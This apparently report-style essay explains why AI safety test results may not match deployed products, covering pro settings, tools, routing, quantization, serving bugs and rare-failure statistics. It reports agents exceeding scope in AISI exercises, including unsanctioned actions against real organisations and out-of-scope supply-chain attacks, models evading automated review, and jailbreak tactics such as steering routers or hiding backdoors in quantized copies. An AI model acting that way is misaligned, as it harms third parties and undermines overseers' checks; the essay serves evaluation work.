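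OpenAI followed a similar policy with GPT-5.5, and its published results for the Pro setting show how well the proxy worked. On questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 stayed below the expert consensus score of 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals, while GPT-5.5 Pro reached 81.67%. In biochemistry, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, 1.35 points above GPT-5.4, and Pro scored 39.26%, 8.29 points above it. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a 30% jump would call for further investigation, and neither gain came near that.

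GPT-5.5's scores were a rather poor proxy for Pro's, but they were good enough for the decision OpenAI had to make, because it was already treating the model as High in biology and applying the corresponding safeguards. If outscoring the experts had been the trigger for those safeguards, testing only GPT-5.5 would have missed that Pro met it.

OpenAI has been less open about other pro models. It released GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, neither with its own system card. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Parv Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected that they could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, which they thought was probably the best system in the world at several dangerous kinds of task. They noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary model and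 seeing that the Pro model did much better.

They soon corrected part of their post. The practice went back at least to o3-pro, other people had complained about it before, and the pro "models" were probably the ordinary weights with extra software on top. One commenter suggested that OpenAI could defend itself by arguing that if the tests show the weights are safe in any harness a malicious user might build, they must also be safe in OpenAI's.

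That defence is valid, but it rests on the demanding assumption that the tests draw as much out of the ordinary model as the pro setting does. OpenAI itself describes its capability results as a lower bound. The figures for GPT-5.5 Pro, published the month after GPT-5.4 Pro's release, are some evidence that ordinary testing falls short. An outsider can run the ordinary model many times and have another model pick the best answer, but without access to the hidden reasoning this only approximates OpenAI's product. On capability, then, Mahajan and the co-author had the stronger argument. Repeating the tests on which the ordinary model came close to a threshold, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, would be enough to satisfy them on this point without a full second system card.

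### Tools and internet access

A model that can run code can use it to make more tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run programs, and the model wrote map readers, search algorithms and planners for individual games, and in some cases small libraries. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. That joint performance is the right basis for a capability claim, provided that users can get the same tools.

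Removing a tool can also make a product worse. ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, but many apps built on the same models do not use it, so OpenAI measured GPT-5's factual errors with browsing on and off. An error rate measured only with browsing would probably understate the errors of an app without it, which matters if the app gives medical advice.

Tools also expose models to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page, email or other material the model will read. Before the GPT-5 launch, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, the links that let it read a user's other accounts. They reported 47 findings, including 10 issues that OpenAI considered notable. OpenAI changed the safeguards and the handling of connectors before release and planned more work on the remaining risks. Testing the model without its connectors would have been of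 little use here because the groups were looking for weaknesses in the whole system.

Some kinds of misconduct are possible only with internet access. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations, as Civil Service World reported in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI had turned on live internet access so that the agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. But it had not told them explicitly what they could use the internet for, and OpenAI notes that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. In a sealed simulation, the same agents could not have harmed anyone outside it. The result is not a failure rate for any product, because the models were not on sale in the configurations that AISI used.

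### System prompts

A system prompt does not change a model's weights, but it can help the model use more of its ability and can change its behaviour within minutes. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. No safety test of Grok's weights could have ruled out this behaviour.

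OpenAI also used a prompt as a quick fix that spring. When it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service. OpenAI later wrote in the GPT-5 system card that prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" than post-training. That may well be true of a general habit such as flattery, which OpenAI addressed in GPT-5 through training, but a specific instruction was clearly enough to change Grok's behavior.

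Outside developers can write prompts too. OpenAI trains GPT-5.5 to ask for confirmation before risky actions when it operates a computer, following a policy that OpenAI puts in the system message and lets app developers customise. If a developer loosens the policy, the same weights run with fewer checks, so OpenAI's results under its own policy are weak evidence of how often that app will do something the user did not want. A propensity claim about a model that other companies build on needs tests with a range of prompts, including hostile ones like those Apollo used on the early Opus 4 snapshot.

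### Routing between models

A request to "GPT-5" in ChatGPT could go to any of several models. At launch, a router sent easy questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to gpt-5-thinking. Once users reached their usage limits, smaller versions handled their requests. OpenAI published separate jailbreak results for the two main models. On prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%.

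If the router sends a share *w* of such prompts to the fast model, and which model gets a prompt has nothing to do with how hard it is to resist, the system fails at a rate of

0.5% + 6.1% × *w*.

The failure rate is 3.6% when the router splits the prompts evenly and 6.0% when it sends nine in ten to the fast model. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as how often users switched models, so the failure rate could change after launch even if neither model did.

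The average is also the wrong figure for a claim about determined attackers. The router considered what users wrote, including phrases such as "think hard about this", so an attacker could try to steer towards the weaker model. A safeguard claim should therefore use 6.6%. A capability claim should use the strongest model that a user can reach, which need not be the largest. On OpenAI's simulated networks, gpt-5-thinking solved no scenario without hints, but the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one in 2 of 30 trials. With hints, the smaller model solved that scenario consistently and became the first model to solve a harder one. OpenAI says the likely reason is that the larger model typically stopped sooner. On these tasks, falling back to the smaller model could therefore increase the danger.

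### Tests with safeguards off

Classifiers limit how much of a model's ability users can access, so testers switch them off to learn what the underlying model can or would do. AISI did this in September 2026 with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation that touched no real systems. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, although such attacks were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

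These rates are good evidence that, in this simulation at least, Astra was readier than its predecessors to exceed its instructions. They leave open how often the product would do so with its safeguards on. If the safeguards stop a share *c* of the attacks that Astra would otherwise complete, the rate falls to

29.2% × (1 − *c*),

which is 2.9% if they stop nine in ten and 0.3% if they stop 99 in 100. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, but a test with the classifiers off cannot measure *c*. And 29.2% may itself be too high or too low, since the main limitation AISI named was that the model may have acted differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

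OpenAI reached a more favourable view of Astra's conduct in its own system card. It simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both findings may be correct, because everyday programming and a security exercise present different opportunities to misbehave, and a model can improve in one setting and get worse in the other. If so, neither test supports the broad claim that Astra is "better aligned than Sol".

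Developers also leave safeguards out when they estimate how a model will behave in ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4, had the new model write the last reply, and counted policy violations. It estimated, for instance, that about 0.056% of replies might break its harassment policy. OpenAI expects the true rates to be lower because the product has further protections, but it also warned that the method is sometimes significantly biased. When it regenerated GPT-5.4's own replies in the same way, the results differed from GPT-5.4's behavior in production. Leaving out the safeguards pushes the estimate up, but other errors could still push it below the true rate.

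### When a cautious setting is not cautious

A mismatch between test and product is conservative if it makes the dangerous result at least as likely in the test as in use. For capability claims, this usually means giving the tested model more computing power, better tools and fewer restrictions than customers get. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for severe risks at the longest output length it had trained the model to produce, which exceeded the highest setting then available to outside developers. That was probably conservative, since longer runs seem to have helped the smaller model on the simulated networks.

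A helpful-only model can score lower than the standard model, even though it never refuses and so should reveal everything it can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested both versions of GPT-5 before release. On its test of knowledge about human pathogens, gpt-5-thinking scored 53.7% and the helpful-only variant scored 42.9%. SecureBio ran each test ten times, and the gap is about eight times its standard error, so random variation between runs does not explain it. The variant also scored lower on both virology tests, while the two models scored about the same on the remaining two tests. An older model, o3, showed a similar drop on the pathogen test, from 58.3% to 46.0%.

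Removing refusals could raise scores only slightly on these tests, because the ordinary model rarely refused the questions. The extra training that produced the helpful-only variant may have reduced its ability, though the two GPT-5 snapshots were 13 days apart and may have differed in other ways. Whatever the cause, a developer who reported just the helpful-only score as a worst case would have understated what the ordinary model knew.

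Testing only the ordinary model would not have been enough either, because it refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tasks and long written tasks. Only the helpful-only variant could show any ability there. The cautious course is to run both and use the higher score on each test. OpenAI took a similar approach with a single model on GPT-5.5's tacit-knowledge questions by also reporting the score with every refusal counted as correct. Refusals can't lower a score calculated this way, but it can greatly overstate ability when they are common.

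"Safeguards off" can also mean that only some safeguards are off. OpenAI disabled GPT-5.5's biological content filters for SecureBio, but the model still refused so often on one set of agent tasks that the refusals limited the analysis. Switching off the filters leaves refusal training in place, which is why AISI and its American counterpart also received a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals.

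Many tests differ from real use in some ways that make success easier and others that make it harder. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had expected to hold out for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had disabled the model's safeguards and included no defenders, and a Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A router fault also gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended, as Help Net Security reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). These conditions made success easier than it would be for a customer attacking a well-defended company. But AISI thought that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved the results.

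AISI described its findings as the models' minimum capabilities. That is a fair judgment of their skill, since the models devised new techniques to get in and AISI had planted no route for them to find. But the success rate is not a minimum for attacks on real companies, where defenders would respond and the router fault would be absent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

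## Numerical precision and serving software

Two companies can run the same weights with the same system prompt and still give users different answers. Whoever serves a model decides how precisely to store its numbers, which chips to use, how many requests to process together and what code picks each word. If the developer publishes the weights, every hosting company makes these choices for itself, while a developer that keeps its weights private makes them too, sometimes separately for each type of chip. Most of the evidence on how these choices affect safety comes from small open models, because outsiders can run those in several ways and compare the results.

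### Rounding the weights

Quantization means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and money. Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit numbers, and a 4-bit copy takes up little more than a quarter of the space. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software has to round every weight to one of them.

One common method works on groups of 64 weights. Suppose the smallest weight in a group is −0.30 and the largest is 0.45. Sixteen evenly spaced values across that range are 0.75 / 15 = 0.05 apart. To store a weight of 0.12, the software takes these steps:

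1. It subtracts the smallest weight: 0.12 − (−0.30) = 0.42.
2. It divides by the spacing: 0.42 / 0.05 = 8.4.
3. It rounds to the nearest whole number and stores 8.
4. When the model runs, it converts the 8 back into a weight: −0.30 + 8 × 0.05 = 0.10.

The weight has shrunk by a sixth. Eight bits allow 256 values, which reduces the spacing to about 0.003, and the same weight is rounded to 0.1206. An unusually large weight widens the spacing for its whole group, so other methods try to limit the resulting error. Two popular ones, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to help choose the rounded values.

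### Effects on refusals and truthfulness

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared quantized copies of three small chat models with the originals. In one test, each model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it could continue or abandon. As rated by an AI judge, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content for 24.2% of requests, up from 18.0% for the original. Based on Kaya's own labels, the rise was 19.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33.

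In contrast, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original on a different test of 400 jailbreak prompts with no prepared opening. The original complied with 45.0% of them and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change, and neither did any 8-bit copy once Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

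Kaya then tested whether random errors as large as the real rounding errors would have the same effect. They moved the two affected models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero, so the direction of each shift depended on the particular errors. A copy of Llama-3.2-3B with only half the rounding error predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, but its jailbreak compliance rate was 5.8 points lower. A developer who checked only how well the model predicted text would probably have missed the drop.

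Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger changes across 51 combinations of model and precision, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies refused harmful requests at least 12 points less often, although their text quality held steady or improved. The largest drop was 68 points, in a GPTQ copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. These results depend a good deal on how refusals are counted. When an AI judge counted them, no GPTQ copy changed by more than about 51 points, and copies with roughly five to eight bits per weight changed by less than 3 points.

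The name of a quantization method does not reliably predict its effect. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model refused 23 percentage points less often, while Kaya found no significant change in an AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B. The two studies used different prompts and may have used different copies. Their results agree more closely for Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format popular on personal computers. Kaya found no shift in either of the two models tested with it. In all six of Kadadekar's models, it changed refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points, though Kadadekar still rejected one of those copies after further checks.

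Human raters have also judged a 4-bit copy to be as safe as the original. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists rate answers to 1,067 risky questions. The linguists judged 90.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers safe at full precision, 90.8% with a 4-bit method called QUIK and 78.8% with a 2-bit method. But an AI judge rated QUIK the least safe of three 4-bit methods for another model, Mistral-7B.

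The same experiment shows how the wrong test can hide a loss of safety. Kharinaev and colleagues included a copy of Llama that had been deliberately modified to stop refusing requests. The linguists judged only 58.7% of its answers safe, yet it scored 73.9% on a multiple-choice safety test, the same as the original model. The modified model could still identify the safe answer from a list, so a developer who used that test to approve a quantized copy could have missed a complete loss of refusals.

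There is less evidence on truthfulness. Kharinaev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which truthfulness dropped significantly at 2 bits while social biases largely stayed the same. Kadadekar compared text quality with several safety measures, using tests that included truthfulness and bias, and found no pair of quality and safety measures that moved together in every model.

Ordinary quantization is a fairly small concern for capability claims. Rounding usually makes a model somewhat less capable, so a full-precision result remains a reasonable upper bound. Claims about propensity or safeguards are less secure because quantization can make a model refuse more or less often, and only a test of the version users get can show which happened.

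### Stable averages and changed answers

As with successive checkpoints, the average refusal rate can stay level after quantization while many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives a clear example. The KV cache is the model's working memory of the text it has already processed, and a host can quantize it as well as the weights. The experiment put 320 harmful prompts to several models before and after doing so. The published percentages imply these counts for two of them:

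| Prompts | Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Refused before and after | 101 | 184 |
| Refused before, answered after | 19 | 25 |
| Answered before, refused after | 22 | 61 |
| Answered before and after | 178 | 50 |
| Refusal rate before | 37.5% | 65.3% |
| Refusal rate after | 38.4% | 76.6% |

If a model gains *g* refusals and loses *l* across *n* prompts, its refusal rate changes by (*g* − *l*)/*n*, but (*g* + *l*)/*n* of the outcomes change. Mixtral's refusal rate rose by 3/320, or 0.9 percentage points, but 41 outcomes (12.8%) changed. Llama looked considerably safer on average, but it answered 25 harmful requests that it had previously refused.

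These changes are common because many prompts are borderline for the model. In Kaya's test with prepared openings, the 8-bit copies matched the originals word for word in 7% to 35% of replies. The judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, depending on the model, but no model's overall rate changed significantly. Running the original twice produced identical text, so the tiny rounding errors must have caused the differences.

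Quantization can change a model's responses to individual requests without changing its average refusal rate. A claim that the model refuses 95% of some class of requests can therefore still hold for the quantized copy, but a claim that it refuses one particular request, such as a request for a known nerve agent recipe, needs a fresh test of that request. If testers found a dangerous prompt and the developer trained the model to refuse it, the quantized copy may answer it again.

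### Busy servers and the order of sums

The same weights at the same precision can also produce different answers to the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models normally pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so in theory it should give the same answer every time.

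Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then does the same after adding the second 0.004, so the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have". In one run it gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice, so the two answers diverge.

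Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a server processes together). In a common 16-bit format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem competition maths test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. On a larger set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation almost vanished with 32-bit arithmetic, which requires more computing resources.

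Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of sums to parallel threads on the chip. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this, pointing out that a chip repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. The company attributes the changes to batch size, because the software splits up its sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size in turn depends on how many other people are using the service. Yuan and colleagues' experiment doesn't rule this out, since they varied batch size too. *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post about the company's work, reports that 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. After the engineers made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

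A single run at temperature 0 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows only one of several answers that users might get. Repeating each prompt many times, under loads like those in real use, gives a better estimate of the model's behavior. The evidence above does not suggest that a busy server makes a model more dangerous on average.

### Anthropic's 2025 infrastructure faults

Serving software can also have bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips and says it holds them all to strict equivalence standards.

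As far as Anthropic's figures show, the bug that affected the most requests was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic then increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a much larger share of their requests misrouted than the average. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

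On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight days.

The remaining bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem in the TPU software. The software did some calculations at 16 bits and others at 32, so different parts of it could rank different tokens as most likely, and it sometimes dropped the most likely token from consideration. In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into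 instructions for the chip. A fast approximate method for finding the most likely tokens now sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Of the three errors, Anthropic published percentages only for the routing error, and it gave no request counts for any of them, so outsiders can't work out how many answers went wrong.

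Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups, but the evaluations it ran did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users.

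Anthropic describes all this as a loss of quality and reports no harmful answers. Refusals could still be unusually vulnerable to such a bug. Kaya cites research showing that refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose a model would open with a refusal 97% of the time and with "Sure" 3% of the time. If the software dropped the most likely token, every affected reply would begin with "Sure". A model can correct a slip in a maths problem a line later, but Kaya's test with prepared openings suggests that models do not always recover from a compliant start.

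Complaints about a model's quality don't always result from server problems. Anthropic's later review, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced a new set of problems to changes in Claude Code and related products and found that the API was unaffected.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address where programs send requests to a hosted model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes how a customer can check whether an endpoint serves the model its provider claims. The customer sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

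For each prompt, the test compares pairs of answers and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Call that count *k*. If *y* and *y*′ are answers from the trusted copy and *z* and *z*′ are answers from the endpoint, the distance between the two sources is

E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)],

where E means the average over pairs. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes it is" and "yes it was", and the endpoint answers "no it is" and "no it was". Each source's two answers match in 2 positions. Across the sources, the four possible pairs match in 1.5 positions on average, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

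The customer can check whether a distance is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance after each shuffle. If the original distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the sources probably differ.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from each source, using 25 prompts. Their test detected a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, 77.4% of the time (the median power). It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected extra training on code when the prompts were passages from Wikipedia, which suggests that even narrow training changes a model's output on unrelated text.

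Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024, at less than a dollar per check. They accepted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights, but 11 endpoints still failed. Perplexity's failed on every set of prompts, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed on every set. One endpoint was about as far from the published Llama weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

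The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the work before publication. Together AI was also one of only two hosts that disclosed such changes to their service at the time, and it disclosed quantization. Either its tested endpoints ran unquantized weights or the test failed to detect the quantization. The audit is two years old, and hosts may have changed their practices since, though Abraham and Bucknall still found gaps in what hosts disclose about quantization.

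Newer methods use other evidence. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares an endpoint with a local copy of the model. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, then ranks the endpoint's answer among them by the probability the local copy assigns to each. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. *DiFR*'s own method uses the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. A tester who knows the seed can work out which token a faithful server should have picked, allowing for small rounding differences. *AgentProv* (2026) asks the endpoint and a trusted copy to choose between tools, then compares how often they pick each one. If the trusted copy picks a search tool 70% of the time and a calculator 30%, while the endpoint picks them 60% and 40% of the time, the squared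 distance for that task is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy of it, so they can compare an endpoint only with its own earlier answers or with another endpoint of the same name. An outside evaluator can do better by saving a few hundred answers from the checkpoint it tested and comparing them with the public model's answers after launch. Changes to the system prompt or safeguards could also make the answers differ, so the evaluator would need to match those or ask the developer what had changed.

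### Limits of identity tests

A failed identity test is a good reason to repeat the safety tests on the endpoint, but it does not show that the endpoint is less safe. In Kaya's experiments, the 8-bit copies worded most of their replies differently, but how often they complied with harmful requests did not change significantly. Gao and colleagues tested hosts with three sets of prompts, requesting code, general help and continuations of Wikipedia passages, and none of the sets was designed to elicit harm.

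An endpoint can pass the test and still differ from the trusted copy, even on the sampled prompts. The test can miss a difference by chance, or because it compares answers one position at a time. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes, safe" half the time and "no, unsafe" the other half, while the endpoint answers "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often. Each word appears at a given position equally often in both models' answers, so the distance is exactly zero, however many answers the customer collects. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a distance of zero does not prove that two models are the same.

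Prompts outside the sample are a bigger problem for safety. If two endpoints differ on only one prompt in 10,000, a random set of 25 prompts has about a 0.25% chance of including one where they differ. Collecting more answers to the same 25 prompts doesn't improve those odds. The difference could also be deliberate. Kaya cites Egashira and colleagues, who showed that an attacker can build a model that is harmless at full precision but misbehaves once quantized. If the attacker limited the bad behaviour to prompts containing a rare phrase, ordinary questions would be very unlikely to reveal it.

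## Rare failures and the scale of use

Even when a developer tests exactly the weights, configuration and serving software that it ships, the test can miss failures that only rare prompts trigger. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a typical test uses hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen many times in the first week after launch.

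### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a model fails on each trial with probability *p*, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how high *p* could be after a clean test, set that probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which holds when *p* is small. A model with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

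If a model gives no harmful answer in 3,000 trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. Over 100 million conversations, that would mean up to 100,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to tell. The developer would need 300 million trials without a failure to show that 100 million conversations would produce no more than one on average. Whether 100,000 failures are tolerable depends on the safety claim. That many rude replies might be, but even one usable set of instructions for a dangerous pathogen could be too many.

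A reported failure rate of 0% therefore means little without the number of trials. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra did so in 0%. With any reasonable number of trials, that is a real improvement, but the upper bound on Astra's true rate would be 3% after 100 trials and 0.3% after 1,000.

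Only trials in which the failure could have happened count towards *n*. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra never tried to get round an automatic review of its actions, while Sol's rate was 5%. If every task gave Astra a reason to try, the rule of three puts its rate below about 1 in 18,000. If only 1,000 tasks did, the bound is 0.3%. Imperfect grading also raises the bound, since a grader that catches half of all failures doubles it to 6/*n*.

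### Samples that are too alike or too unlike real use

Test prompts often come in families. A tester might write 30 scenarios and make 100 variants of each, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle its siblings well too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each family and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes within it. With a correlation of 0.3, the 3,000 prompts are worth

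3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 98

independent ones, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.1% to about 3%.

Even a random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 74% chance of missing a subject that comes up in one conversation in 10,000. If the model fails in half of the conversations on that subject, 100 million conversations would still include 5,000 failures.

Most safety tests are not random samples of use. OpenAI builds one of its standard tests, Challenging Prompts, from real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) compares results on this test with what happened in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the hard prompts for that category, but in only 0.039% of sampled replies to users. For non-violent wrongdoing, it failed on 0.0% of the hard prompts, but about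 0.011% of real replies broke the policy. The failure rate on hard prompts was therefore an upper limit on the rate in actual use for hateful content, but not for non-violent wrongdoing.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can try again after a refusal and needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is

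1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* at 0.1% and *k* at 1,000, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. A safeguard that holds 99.9% of the time is therefore more likely than not to fail at least once against someone who runs a script to make 1,000 attempts overnight.

In the formula, *p* must be the success rate of the prompts the attacker actually uses, which an average can hide. A 0.1% average might mean that every prompt works once in 1,000 tries, or that one prompt in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating the same prompt 1,000 times is almost always useless, but trying 1,000 different prompts gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Once the attacker finds the prompt that works, every later attempt with it succeeds. If *p* differs between prompts, the probability of at least one success becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1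 − *p*ₖ).

Real attackers also learn from refusals, which raises *p*, and they share what works. Failures cluster when attackers find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search for such jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI also looks for unsafe patterns across conversations. If that stops an attacker after 20 attempts, the chance of success in the example falls from 63% to 2%, without any change to the model.

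### Forecasting from near misses

A model that refuses a query may still have come close to answering it. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use these near misses to forecast failures. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two refused queries may have elicitation probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred, and the second gives much more reason to expect failures.

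The method concentrates on the queries with the highest probabilities. It converts each probability into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. If a fraction 1/*n* of queries score at least *ψ*, the method assumes that

ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*

for large *n*. Ordinary regression gives *a* and *b*, and extending the line gives the scores to expect among many more queries. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions the top of a distribution takes one of three forms, and the line holds for one of them, the Gumbel form.

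In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the size of the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size, so the forecast keeps shrinking it by a quarter:

| Worst queries | Size of exponent | Elicitation probability, at least |
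|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues use such a line to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries, the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one answer out of many will be bad.

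For the main experiment, a helpful-only Claude model wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been much larger. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also guessed too low, the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

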